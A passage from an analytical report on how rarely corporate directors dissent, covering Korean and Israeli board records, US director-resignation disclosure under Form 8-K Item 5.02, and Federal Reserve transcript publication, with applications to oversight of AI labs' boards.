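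Korea's four largest financial groups, KB, Shinhan, Hana and Woori, had a similar record in 2025. Their boards met 51 times and voted on 168 items, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1 Dissent Among 168 Agenda Items*. KB's plan to buy back and cancel some of its shares was the only item that drew a dissenting vote, and it passed. The newspaper 서울신문 reported on financial holding companies in *내부 평가 ‘최고점’ 86%… 금융 회장님 견제 못 하는 사외이사* (2026), and its wider count found one opposing vote in about 6,100 board and committee votes. The companies had given 68 of their 79 outside directors the top internal rating.

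These directors very likely had something to object to, since the sector had just been through several years of improper loans and mis-sold investments. But they had a reason to keep quiet, because an outside director at a financial group usually serves two years and then needs reappointment every year, and critics say the chief executive influences who gets it.

### Proposals that never reach the vote

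An official at one of the financial groups told the newspaper that directors discuss items thoroughly before anyone submits them, so a lack of dissenting votes doesn't mean that the board just follows management. But an outside director at a large conglomerate said that in many cases companies don't submit items that are likely to fail.

Both accounts could be true, which makes the published rate of dissent nearly impossible to interpret. Suppose executives at one company draft 1,000 proposals, and directors would object to 30. The executives sound out the directors and drop 25 of the 30. Directors then object to five of the 975 proposals that reach a vote, and the company reports dissent on 0.5% of items. At a second company, directors would object to five of 1,000 proposals, and the executives drop none. It also reports 0.5%, so the rate doesn't show that the first company's directors stopped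 25 proposals before the vote.

The Korean count shows some of this hidden influence. Boards approved nine items only after outside directors got them changed, one more than the eight they rejected or deferred. Four of the nine were at POSCO Holdings, where the changes affected internal accounting rules and executive pay. A simple tally of approvals would not distinguish these nine from the other 2,912 items that passed.

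But nine items in 2,929 is still very few. Committees would be an obvious place for outside directors to reshape proposals in advance, yet the newspaper found only six cases in which a committee's opinion led to an item being deferred or amended. Informal conversations don't appear in those records, so outside directors could have influenced many more proposals. But the director who said that doomed items never get submitted also wanted outside directors to have a formal role in reviewing items beforehand, which suggests that they often don't have one. Executives may be screening proposals mainly for what the controlling shareholder will accept.

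If careful screening of proposals fully explained the near-unanimous votes, the choice of directors also shouldn't matter much, because nothing objectionable would reach them. A change in Korean law made it possible to test this.

### What happened when long-serving directors had to leave

In January 2020 Korea barred listed companies from reappointing an outside director who had served more than six years at the company, or more than nine across its business group. Kim and colleagues treated the rule as a natural experiment, because it was imposed from outside and let them compare behaviour before and after. Of the 3,669 outside directors in their data, 803 were over the limit, at 637 companies. Nearly half of these directors left at the 2020 annual meetings, and most of the others could stay until their terms ended.

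Investors seem to have liked the idea. Around the first announcement in September 2019, shares in companies with long-serving directors did about 1.5 percentage points better than shares in similar companies without them, although the government announced other governance reforms on the same day.

From 2018 to 2021, outside directors at the 637 companies cast 87,464 votes and voted no 110 times, a rate of 0.13%. Including abstentions, the rate rose from 0.11% in the two years before the change to 0.25% in the two years after it. Kim and colleagues trace the increase to three channels.

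| Channel | Comparison | Share of votes cast against |
|---|---|---|
| Long-serving directors left | Long-serving directors and other outside directors, 2018–19 | 0.067% and 0.150% |
| New directors took their seats | Long-serving directors in 2018–19 and new directors in 2020–21 | 0.054% and 0.177% |
| Second-term directors objected more | Second-term directors in 2018–20 and in 2021 | 0 to 0.12% and 0.32% |

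The evidence is best for the departure of long-serving directors, but it rests on very few no votes. In 2018 and 2019, long-serving directors voted no 15 times in 22,454 votes, and other outside directors 28 times in 18,611. With controls for the company and the director, the difference is only weakly significant unless abstentions are included. The data for 2020 and 2021 are more convincing. Long-serving directors who were still on their boards voted no once in 7,963 votes. At the other directors' rate, they would have done so about 14 times.

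The newcomers objected at a rate of 0.177%, almost the same as the 0.17% for all outside directors without long service in those two years, so they weren't especially combative. Most of the gain seems to have come from replacing long-serving directors, who objected even less often.

There is only weak evidence that the six-year limit freed second-term directors to object, as a similar limit seems to have done in China. First-term directors' rate of no votes also rose in 2021, to 0.26%, and the change in the gap between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that a Korean director who has served six years at one company may hope for three more at an affiliate, and so still have a reason to be agreeable.

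The timing also makes it less clear that the new limit caused the rise in no votes. Outside directors cast only six in 2020, the first year of the limit, and 61 in 2021. Kim and colleagues don't know why second-term directors took a year to react, and something else about 2021 may have contributed to the rise.

Still, the disclosure rule was the same throughout, and long-serving directors objected less than their colleagues at the same group of companies. Screening can't fully explain Korea's unanimous votes, because some directors were willing to say no to things that others let through. If the same holds at AI labs, a yes vote from a director in her eighth year is weaker evidence than one from a director in her second. But even after the reform, fewer than 0.3% of the Korean votes were against or abstentions.

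### Boards whose members differ

*Does Board Demographic Diversity Enhance Cognitive Diversity and Monitoring?* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2022) found that Korean directors were more likely to dissent if their tenure and experience differed from their colleagues'. Boards with a mixture of tenures, experience and genders also dissented more. Share prices reacted worse to a director's resignation if that director had ever dissented. After a board rejected a proposal because of dissent, the company's value and internal governance improved and its risk fell.

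In Kim and Oh's draft, which covers 200 large Korean companies from 2001 to 2014, only 27% of proposals with a dissenting vote passed unchanged. This gives dissent more practical weight in Korea than in China, where boards usually passed contested proposals anyway. The largest Korean companies must give outside directors at least half the seats, which is enough to block a proposal. Those directors may also save their no votes for proposals they expect to defeat, as Warther's model would predict. Dissent would then coincide with rejection even if the individual no votes persuaded nobody.

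It is less clear whether rejecting proposals would help an AI lab. The draft found that rejection raised the value of complex companies but lowered it in fast-changing industries, where a missed opportunity is expensive. Kang and colleagues report an overall improvement, but AI changes faster than most industries, and company value is a poor measure of whether a safety decision was good.

### What eleven Israeli boards said before they voted

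In *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) had much better access. They obtained complete, uncensored minutes from eleven companies, nine wholly owned by the Israeli state and two about half owned by it. The minutes record what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. They run to 4,758 pages and cover one year per company, between 2007 and 2009.

Schwartz-Ziv read all of it and coded 2,459 items by hand. For each one she noted whether the board made a decision or only heard an update, whether it followed the chief executive's proposal, and whether everyone voted the same way. She also noted whether the directors asked for more information or took an initiative, such as amending the proposal.

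Boards in the study disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time, according to the tables in the 2011 working paper and the abstract of the journal version, *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013). Most of that was partial disagreement, and boards went fully against the chief executive in only 0.9% of decisions. The working paper's abstract and a summary by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach both mistakenly give the rate of disagreement as 3.3%, which is the share of votes that weren't unanimous.

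The working paper is also inconsistent about how many of the 2,459 items were decisions, giving 1,422 in some places and 1,037 in others. Its breakdown by subject adds up to roughly 1,422, so 1,422 is almost certainly right. The paper's statement that updates outnumbered decisions therefore appears to be backwards.

The 3.3% is an average of the eleven companies' rates, and it is raised considerably by one company where 18.8% of votes weren't unanimous. The median rate was 1.2%. Weighting every decision equally gives 2.5%, which happens to match the figure for disagreement with the chief executive.

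| Records | What the figure counts | Share with a vote against or an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Korean conglomerate affiliates | Agenda items | 0.5% (15 of 2,929) |
| Four Korean financial groups | Agenda items | 0.6% (1 of 168) |
| Kim and colleagues, Korea | Individual votes by outside directors | 0.18% (159 of 87,464) |
| Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, Israel | Decisions by boards and committees | 2.5% (about 36 of 1,422) |

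The rate for individual votes is lower than the rate for items because a single objection makes the whole item count as split. Comparing items with decisions, the Israeli boards split about five times as often as the Korean ones. The Israeli votes were confidential, so the difference fits Khanna and Ma's suspicion that a disclosure rule pushes disagreement out of the formal vote. It is only a hint, though, because the companies, laws and years all differ, and Korea has no comparable records from before its rule for a proper test.

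### Arguments that ended in a yes vote

The Israeli minutes show plenty of disagreement before the vote. In many cases the directors were still divided when the discussion ended, but those in the minority voted with the majority, as Visser and Swank's united-front model predicts.

The directors asked for more information, took an initiative or declined to follow the chief executive at least once in 63% of the meetings, but on only 19% of items. The share of meetings is higher because an average meeting had about six items. If the 19% of items had been scattered at random, about 73% of meetings would have had at least one, so the activity was somewhat concentrated in certain meetings. At the least active company, directors asked for more information on only 1% of items.

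The directors were most active on audits, purchases and staff matters, while formal strategy took up only about 1% of the items. One board spent two meetings deciding which employees should get a company car and wrote a new policy on it. At another company, the chief executive chose a major strategic partner himself and told the board afterwards. Two meetings later he asked the directors to approve the legal papers, which was the only decision they made on the matter. A tally of the board's votes would leave out the most important decision, the choice of partner. A tally would also leave out the most important decision under Anthropic's ordinary procedure for its Risk Reports.

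Two boards in the study thought their chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board made its chief executive prepare a new budget with large cuts. At the other company, the chief executive replied that the board's interference came close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the directors approved his budget unchanged. A published record of the second vote would make the board look content with the budget.

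Two other boards each approved an expensive early retirement plan. One approved it almost immediately, based on a single cost figure whose assumptions the chief executive hadn't explained. The other received a detailed cost breakdown but still wanted to know who would qualify and whom the company would hire instead, so it postponed approval until the next meeting. Both approvals would look the same in a vote count, but the second is much better evidence that the directors understood the plan. For a model release, it would also help to know what information the directors asked for and whether they waited for it.

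Board votes may not show even a chief executive's removal. At one company, the operating figures got so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. The directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so several times. He found a good position elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach count at least two of the four chief executive departures during their study as forced, although both may have looked voluntary from outside. They needed short interviews with directors to find out what had happened.

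Even minutes as detailed as these don't record what happens outside the meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach believe that boards do most of their work in the boardroom, but they couldn't measure the rest. Their sample is also small and unusual. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned $185 to $350 a meeting and whose reappointment didn't depend on their performance or the company's. The chief executive could attend meetings but couldn't be a director. These directors had less to fear from the chief executive than most, which makes it more striking that they still followed his proposals 97.5% of the time.

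The brief minutes that American companies usually keep would reveal far less. For the second budget meeting, they might record only that the board discussed and approved the budget. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach could see the directors back down because the Israeli minutes recorded what each director said and nobody expected to publish them.

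## Director resignations in the United States

American companies do not publish their directors' votes or minutes, so the main sign of disagreement visible to outsiders is a director leaving. If a director leaves a listed company over a disagreement, the company must describe it within days, but large companies almost never report such disagreements.

### What a company must report

The duty to report a director's departure comes from Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between their regular financial reports. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended the form to cover the departure of any director for any reason, as FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K* describes.

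A company has four business days to file after a director tells it that she has decided to resign, retire or refuse to stand for re-election. According to SEC staff guidance, she doesn't have to put this in writing, and a conditional resignation counts, but discussing the possibility of resigning does not.

If a director resigns for a reason other than a disagreement, the company has to report little more than the resignation and its date. If she resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, it must also list the board committees she sat on and briefly describe the circumstances that it believes led her to resign. It must attach anything she wrote to the company about those circumstances. Eckstein and Granov point out in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* that the SEC has never specified which circumstances a company must describe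 or in how much detail.

When a director resigns over a disagreement, the company must also give her a copy of its account. She can reply with a letter explaining where she thinks the account is wrong, and the company must file her letter within two business days. But she doesn't have to write one, so an incomplete account can stand if neither side wants to correct it.

A company can also drop a critical director without filing anything at the time, by not nominating her for another term. Under SEC staff guidance, it has to file a Form 8-K only if she responds by resigning or refusing to stand for re-election. If she serves out her term, investors may notice only that her name is missing from the next list of candidates.

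The SEC has interpreted "disagreement" broadly. In 2006 Thomas Perkins resigned from the board of Hewlett-Packard because he objected to its decision to ask another director to leave after an investigation into boardroom leaks. Hewlett-Packard did not report a disagreement with him over its policies or practices, and the SEC ruled in 2007 that it should have. The staff interpretation based on that case, which PwC reprints, treats an objection to the chairman and board's process as a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. By the same reasoning, an AI lab would probably have to report a disagreement if a director resigned because executives had released a model without consulting the board, even if she had no objection to the model itself.

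However, the SEC only ordered Hewlett-Packard not to break the rule again and didn't fine it. Eckstein and Granov found few other cases in which the SEC had acted over an Item 5.02 filing, and in those the filing was a small part of a larger failure to disclose.

### Which AI labs the rule covers

Item 5.02 applies to American companies that report to the SEC, including all those listed on a US stock exchange. Alphabet and Meta have been subject to it for years. SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI business, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

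Jay Kreps resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, about six months too early for Item 5.02 to apply. If a director resigned today over a model release, Anthropic would have four business days to report the resignation and describe the disagreement. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board, but its trustees are not directors, so Item 5.02 would not seem to require a report if one of them resigned in protest.

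Private labs do not have to make such filings. OpenAI was private when directors left its board in November 2023, so outsiders had to rely on the company's statements and on journalists. If OpenAI's business arm went public, the rule would cover that company's directors, but not people who sit only on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, such as Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that can halt a release. If he resigned because the committee had refused to use that power, outsiders would probably not learn this from an Item 5.02 filing.

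One of several SEC proposals in 2026 to loosen disclosure rules could indirectly affect Item 5.02. On November 13 the SEC (2026) proposed reducing the number of "named executive officers", the executives whose pay a company must report in detail, from typically five or more to two in most cases. Item 5.02 uses the same term, alongside a list of specific posts such as chief financial officer, to define which executives' departures a company must report. If the narrower definition carried over, a lab might no longer have to report that a highly paid head of research had left. The proposal concerns pay disclosure, not directors' departures. It is not final, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies that the existing requirements still apply.

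### Twelve directors in nine years

Eckstein and Granov collected 54,404 Form 8-K filings that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, made between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 3,825 concerned the resignation of a director or senior executive. Only four of those, about 0.1%, disclosed a disagreement. Twelve directors left in those four cases.

| Company | Year | Directors who protested | What they disagreed about |
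|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, a pipeline company | 2016 | 6 | The chief executive's leadership, after they failed to remove him |
| Bio-Rad, a maker of laboratory equipment | 2017 | 4 | "Executive personnel and corporate governance matters" |
| PG&E, a California utility | 2020 | 1 | How the company carried out the state governor's plan for it, and its decision to keep a consulting firm |
| Walgreens Boots Alliance, a pharmacy chain | 2022 | 1 | Its refusal to classify him as independent, which kept him out of several board meetings |

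The 0.1% figure probably understates how often directors leave in open protest. The 3,825 filings cover executives as well as directors, and a company doesn't have to give an executive's reasons for leaving. If half of the filings were about executives, the rate for directors would double to 0.2%. The sample also leaves out companies that had collapsed or shrunk too much to stay in the index by the time Eckstein and Granov collected the data. Boards at those companies may well have quarrelled more.

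Earlier researchers found higher rates. Bar-Hava and colleagues, whom Eckstein and Granov cite, found that about 1.6% of the resignations they collected from 2004 to 2012 involved a disclosed disagreement. Marshall found 278 departures over disagreements between 1994 and 2006. Eckstein and Granov estimate that these made up about 5% of all resignations, but they divided thirteen years of disagreements by six years of resignations, so the estimate is probably too high. Open protest is unusual on any of these figures, but the samples differ too much to show whether it has become rarer.

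Ten of the twelve directors resigned alongside colleagues who shared their objection. This fits Asch's finding that people resist a majority much more easily when they have an ally. It also suggests that a director who is alone in her objection, as a safety-minded director at an AI lab might be, is less likely to explain it publicly.

The Williams case resembles Warther's model, in which directors who try and fail to fire the chief executive may lose their seats. Six directors, nearly half the board, tried to remove the chief executive, Alan Armstrong, lost the vote and resigned. The shares fell by about 6% over the next week, although a multibillion-dollar takeover of Williams had also just collapsed. They rose by nearly 50% over the following months. Investors who sold because of the resignations would have done badly, though this doesn't prove that the six were wrong about Armstrong.

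Eckstein and Granov conclude that companies tend to disclose a disagreement only after the public has heard about it. Their evidence is good for Williams, where the *Wall Street Journal* reported the resignations a day before the company filed. It is weaker for PG&E. Investors there had known for weeks that directors would be leaving, because the governor had demanded a new board, but they did not necessarily know that one of them, Dominique Mielle, objected to how the company was going about it. Eckstein and Granov don't describe any earlier publicity for Walgreens. The filings may therefore have contained more news than Eckstein and Granov suggest.

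PG&E had gone bankrupt after its equipment started wildfires, some of them deadly, and the governor's demands included better safety policies. Of the ten directors who left, only Mielle had a disclosed disagreement, and her letter got little press coverage.

### Why directors leave quietly

Most directors who leave probably have no serious quarrel with the company. They retire, fall ill or take a job that conflicts with the board seat. Eckstein and Granov doubt that these reasons explain nearly all departures, because a seat is prestigious and well paid (directors of S&P 500 companies earned an average of $321,220 in 2023). This is a reasonable argument that some disagreements stay hidden, but it can't show how many.

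If hidden disagreements are at all common, a filing that mentions no disagreement is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose that disagreement causes 5% of departures and that companies disclose one in fifty of those cases, which would produce the observed rate of 0.1%. A filing that mentions no disagreement would then lower the probability of one from 5% to 4.9%.

Eckstein and Granov think fear of being sued is one reason for the silence. They emphasize two 2013 decisions by the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about Delaware companies and would have jurisdiction over directors of OpenAI and Anthropic.

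In *Puda Coal*, the three independent directors who made up the audit committee discovered that the chairman had apparently taken most of the company's assets and sold them to an affiliate without paying the company. They reported what he did but didn't sue to recover the assets. Then all three resigned, which left him as the only director. Shareholders sued the three for breach of fiduciary duty. Chancellor Leo Strine refused to dismiss the claim, because the directors had knowingly left the company under the control of a man they believed had betrayed it.

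*Fuqi*, also known as *Rich v. Chong*, concerned a jewellery company with very weak financial controls. Its directors resigned one after another over about two years. Two cited management's mishandling of an investigation by the audit committee, and another objected that management had hired an accounting firm without the committee's approval. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock also let the shareholders' claim go ahead, and he treated the directors who had protested the same as those who had left quietly.

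Neither decision found anyone liable. At that stage of a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the shareholders' allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a valid claim. Eckstein and Granov argue that the decisions still leave directors unsure when they may safely resign, because neither judge set out a test.

This is a better explanation for why directors stay than for why they leave quietly. The directors in *Puda Coal* were in trouble for abandoning the company, and citing personal reasons in a polite resignation letter would not have helped them. *Fuqi* suggests that protesting doesn't protect a director who leaves, but not that it makes things worse. Both cases were also extreme. A director who resigned from Anthropic over a model release would leave several colleagues behind, and she would be accusing the executives of bad judgment rather than theft. Outside directors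 also seldom pay damages themselves. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases since 1980 in which outside directors had personally paid a settlement or legal expenses.

The decisions could still have a practical effect, because a director thinking of resigning will usually ask a lawyer, and a cautious lawyer may advise her to write as little as possible.

Damage to a director's career is a more convincing reason for silence. According to Eckstein and Granov, Marshall found that directors who resigned in protest lost a net 85% of their board seats over the next five years. They contrast this with Jiang and colleagues' finding that dissenting directors in China gained seats elsewhere, and infer that companies reward directors for dissenting in office but punish them for resigning in protest. That may be true, but the two findings come from different countries as well as involving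 different kinds of dissent. As in the Chinese studies, some of the harm may come from having served at a struggling company, where protest resignations tend to happen.

Loyalty to colleagues can also discourage a protest, which may expose the remaining directors, some of them perhaps friends of the person leaving, to lawsuits and to attention from regulators and reporters. Directors also have money at stake because they receive much of their pay in shares, about 63% of it in one 2023 survey of mid-sized companies. A director who held $5 million of Williams shares would have lost roughly $300,000 in the week after the resignations there.

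The company writes the filing, and it has the same incentive. Eckstein and Granov found that 293 companies in their sample used at least three different expressions for departures, such as "resign", "retire" and "not stand for re-election". They suspect that companies vary the wording to make the news less informative. Some of the variation must reflect different events, since retiring at 75 is different from quitting in the middle of a term. But they also found that companies describe new directors at some length and give departing ones only a sentence or two, which is harder to explain by the facts of each case.

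One proposal would require departing directors to sign the company's account or file their own, with penalties for leaving out important facts. At present, a director who says nothing takes no position on whether the company's account is complete. Under the proposal, a director who didn't file her own account would have to vouch for the company's.

### Peter Thiel's departure from Meta

Peter Thiel was Facebook's first outside investor and joined its board in 2005. In February 2022 the company, by then called Meta, reported that he would not stand for re-election. It mentioned no disagreement, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, praised him publicly.

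Fourteen months later, Reuters and other outlets reported that Thiel had objected to Meta's strategy before he left. He reportedly thought Zuckerberg was too absorbed in the metaverse, a virtual world on which Meta was spending billions, and too complacent about its social media business. He had supposedly raised these concerns with Zuckerberg and the board without success. Eckstein and Granov also cite reports of tension since 2018 over his conservative politics, including a dispute with another director.

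They count this as a case in which a company failed to disclose a disagreement properly, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Item 5.02 requires an explanation if a director leaves *because of* a disagreement, and when Thiel's departure was announced, newspapers reported that he was leaving to help elect candidates aligned with Donald Trump in that year's congressional elections. He may have disliked Meta's strategy but left for politics, in which case the filing complied with the rule, though it still left investors unaware of a dispute over the company's largest bet.

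The other main example, from Tesla in 2018, has a similar weakness. Dave Morton quit as chief accounting officer after less than a month. According to later reports, he was frustrated that nobody was listening to his concerns about Musk's plan to take the company private. But Morton was an executive rather than a director, so Tesla didn't have to explain why he left.

The Thiel case matters for AI labs because directors commonly have more than one reason for resigning. A director who is uneasy about safety may also be tired, busy or starting another company. If she is willing to give one of those as her reason, the lab can report her departure without mentioning safety, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove the filing wrong.

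### Whether departures predict trouble

Even an unexplained departure could be a warning if directors tend to leave when they see problems coming. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz examined this in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), which Eckstein and Granov cite. After independent directors left unexpectedly, companies had worse share returns and operating results, faced more shareholder lawsuits, and made worse acquisitions.

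This pattern could arise because the directors foresaw the trouble, or because the board supervised management less well without them. Director deaths help to distinguish these explanations, since a death also removes a supervisor from the board but does not depend on what the director expected. Fahlenbrach and colleagues used deaths this way and found that the evidence fitted the first explanation better.

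Researchers have also studied companies whose shareholders later sued them for financial fraud. Outside directors left these companies at an unusually high rate during the alleged fraud, before the public knew of it. Departures were especially common where the fraud was serious, for example where the company had invented transactions or later paid a large settlement. Women, directors with larger shareholdings and directors who also sat on other boards were the most likely to leave.

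Directors left the fraud companies more often than they left other companies of similar size. They also left more often when the researchers compared the fraud companies with others that had a similar predicted risk of fraud, calculated from published figures such as accruals and changes in inventory and unpaid customer bills. This suggests that the directors were acting on something that wasn't in the accounts. They may have known about the fraud, or just sensed that management was evasive. The comparisons only partly rule out the possibility that they left because the accounts showed a company in difficulty.

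Both lines of research measure unexpected departures crudely. The fraud researchers, following earlier work, counted any outside director who left before the age of 70. That includes directors who saw trouble, but also a 55-year-old who took a demanding new job. Some of these departures would therefore have had nothing to do with the company, so a single one is hard to interpret.

The fraud research also started with companies already known to be in trouble and looked back at what had happened before, whereas an outsider who hears of a resignation has to estimate how likely trouble is. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of companies are hiding a fraud, and that in a given year an unexpected departure occurs at 15% of those companies and 10% of the others. A departure would then be evidence of fraud, but it would raise the probability only from 2% to about 3%, so about 97 of every 100 such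 departures would come from companies with no fraud.

Even a resignation with public criticism, which should be more informative than a quiet one, can be hard to interpret. Dewally and Peck, in a 2010 study of public resignations that Eckstein and Granov discuss, found that directors go public largely to protect their reputations, and often after the company's sales and operating results have declined. The criticism may come when the trouble is already visible. They also acknowledge that it may reflect only a personality clash or one unhappy director. A younger director's quiet exit may reveal less about her views than an older director's would, because older directors have less reason to worry about their reputations.

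When a director resigns in the United States, investors usually see only the resignation, whereas in China they can often also see that she voted no beforehand and what she objected to.

The largest uncertainty for AI labs is whether directors would foresee safety problems as well as they seem to foresee financial ones. An outside director can suspect from a delayed audit or an evasive answer that something is wrong with a company's finances, and lawsuits and corrected accounts later show whether she was right. A director who resigns because she thinks a lab is testing its models badly may be just as perceptive, but the lab could go years without an accident, and then nobody could tell from the outcome whether she was right.

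## Public committees that publish their disagreements

In the United States, a company director's objection usually becomes public only if she leaves, but members of many public bodies object by name and keep their seats. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has published its members' votes for decades, and the Bank of England has done so for nearly thirty years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also publishes its commissioners' written reasons. The Fed's records are especially useful because they show how members spoke before and after they learned that their full remarks would eventually be published.

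### An unplanned experiment at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee meets about eight times a year to set US interest rates. Its meetings bring together seven governors in Washington, whom the US president nominates and the Senate confirms, and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only twelve vote at any one meeting.

Fed staff had taped FOMC meetings since the mid-1970s to help them write the minutes, as Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) recount in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*. Members believed that staff erased the tapes afterwards. Staff did record over them, but first typed a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy. In October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned of the transcripts on a conference call. The Fed soon agreed to publish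 the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings.

Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair, had warned Congress that publishing the committee's discussions would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test his prediction because the members hadn't chosen the change and few had expected it. The Fed already published its votes, so only the discussion became more public. The equivalent at an AI lab would be a board that already published its vote counts and then started publishing its minutes.

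### How often members disagreed aloud

For *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) read the committee's transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Voting members disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time but cast dissenting votes only 7.5% of the time. These are Meade's corrected figures. The original article put spoken disagreement among voters at 28%, so older accounts overstate it. The gap is probably wider than the corrected figures suggest, because the formal vote also covered the "bias", the committee's hint about its next move, and voting members disagreed with Greenspan's proposed bias 19.1% of the time.

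Like the Israeli directors, these members often argued for one thing and voted for another. Meade suggests that they may have dissented formally only when the disagreement was large, or felt they should support a chair who had to defend the decision before Congress. They could also have been arguing with the next meeting in mind. Meade cites a study that found an even larger gap on the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the justices disagreed in 40% of their private votes and 9% of their published ones.

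Members without a vote disagreed with Greenspan's rate 19.3% of the time, more often than voting members did. Malenko's model predicts something similar, since people with less direct influence have more reason to persuade others. But governors always vote, and they tend to side with the chair more than the regional presidents do, which could explain some of the difference.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used the same records and found, after controlling for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts, that members became less willing to challenge Greenspan after 1993. An earlier version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) found the same effect for opinions on the bias.

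They ran two further checks. Votes were public throughout, so publishing the transcripts shouldn't have affected how members voted, and in the statistical model it didn't. Members should also have become less likely to speak against a proposal and then vote for it, since readers would now notice the inconsistency, and the results were consistent with this.

The raw counts are less clear-cut. Swank and colleagues compared the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992 with the 32 from 1994 to 1997, counting only voting members.

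| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Spoken disagreements by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Dissenting votes by regional presidents | 19 | 11 |
| Members who spoke against the chair's rate but voted for it | 27 | 16 |

Spoken disagreement fell from 14.8% of opinions to 8.4%, and dissenting votes fell slightly more, from 10.8% to 4.1%. If publicity for the discussion had been the only change, the votes should have stayed roughly where they were. In Meade and Stasavage's model, the fall in votes comes from other influences, such as the economy, and these may also explain part of the fall in spoken disagreement. Swank and colleagues doubt that monetary policy became easier to set, because by their measure the second period had more meetings in unusual conditions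 (eight, compared with five).

The votes are also an imperfect measure. A member who no longer hears others criticize the proposal may lose the nerve to vote against it, as Asch's subjects did without an ally. Publishing the discussion could therefore reduce dissenting votes indirectly, even though the rules on votes never changed.

Whether inconsistency fell depends on how it is measured. The number of members who spoke against a rate and then voted for it fell by 41%, but their share of all members who spoke against a rate rose from 56% to 59%.

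### Where the arguments went

Governors account for a surprisingly large part of the change. Their spoken disagreements fell by 71%, compared with 29% for the regional presidents. Swank and colleagues' theory predicts that a committee that has to publish its transcripts will move its arguments to earlier, private meetings, and they think the governors did this. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described frank discussions when the governors met without the regional presidents on the day before the full committee meeting.

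This is good evidence that private meetings took place, but weaker evidence that the transcripts caused them. Greenspan had predicted that members would turn to one-on-one talks if Congress got its way. But President Clinton also appointed several new governors in these years, and they may just have agreed with Greenspan more often.

According to Calomiris (2020), governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of the 76 dissents from 1994 onward. Calomiris argues that members negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting.

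A larger study also finds that the governors changed more. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, coded 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. After 1993, governors' rate of disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points from 29%, while the regional presidents' rate fell by about 4 points.

The presidents also seem to have become more attentive to audiences at home. After 1993, but not before, a president's recommendation depended significantly on whether unemployment in her region was above or below the national rate. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical president had a 29% chance of disagreeing with the chair when regional unemployment was 3 percentage points below the national rate, and about zero chance when it was more than 3 points above. Publicity can therefore lead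 members to try to please outside audiences as well as to conform. On an AI lab's board, one director might try to please investors and another safety researchers.

### Better prepared and less willing to argue

Hansen and colleagues measured how members spoke as well as whether they agreed. They focused on the 19 people who were on the committee when the transcripts came to light, and followed them for about four years before and after. They counted each person's words, questions, statements and numbers. They also used a topic model, a program that sorts words into recurring themes, to see which topics each person discussed.

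They analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, usually from notes prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. Preparation should matter more in the first part, and pressure to agree in the second.

After 1993, the average member used 53% more numbers in the economic discussion. In the policy discussion, members spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They seem to have moved from back-and-forth discussion to speeches. Meyer later heard that presentations had once been more spontaneous, and he soon adopted the practice of writing his own down and reading them aloud.

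These averages are suggestive at best, because the economy changed and the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members who had more experience at the Fed with those who had less. Publicity should affect newcomers more, because members with a long record there have less need to prove themselves. This is another difference-in-differences comparison, so it removes the effect of a recession or a change in editing if both groups were affected equally.

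The table shows how much more a newcomer changed after 1993 than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. Each figure is a percentage of the average before 1993.

| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | −6% (not significant) | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (not significant) | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | −5% (not significant) | +9% |
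| Predicted chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more. They brought more data to the economic discussion and chose topics less similar to their colleagues'. After Greenspan made his proposal, they asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower set of subjects. The results got stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out the governors, so the governors' private meetings can't explain them. When they repeated the test with a made-up change in October 1990, they found almost no effect.

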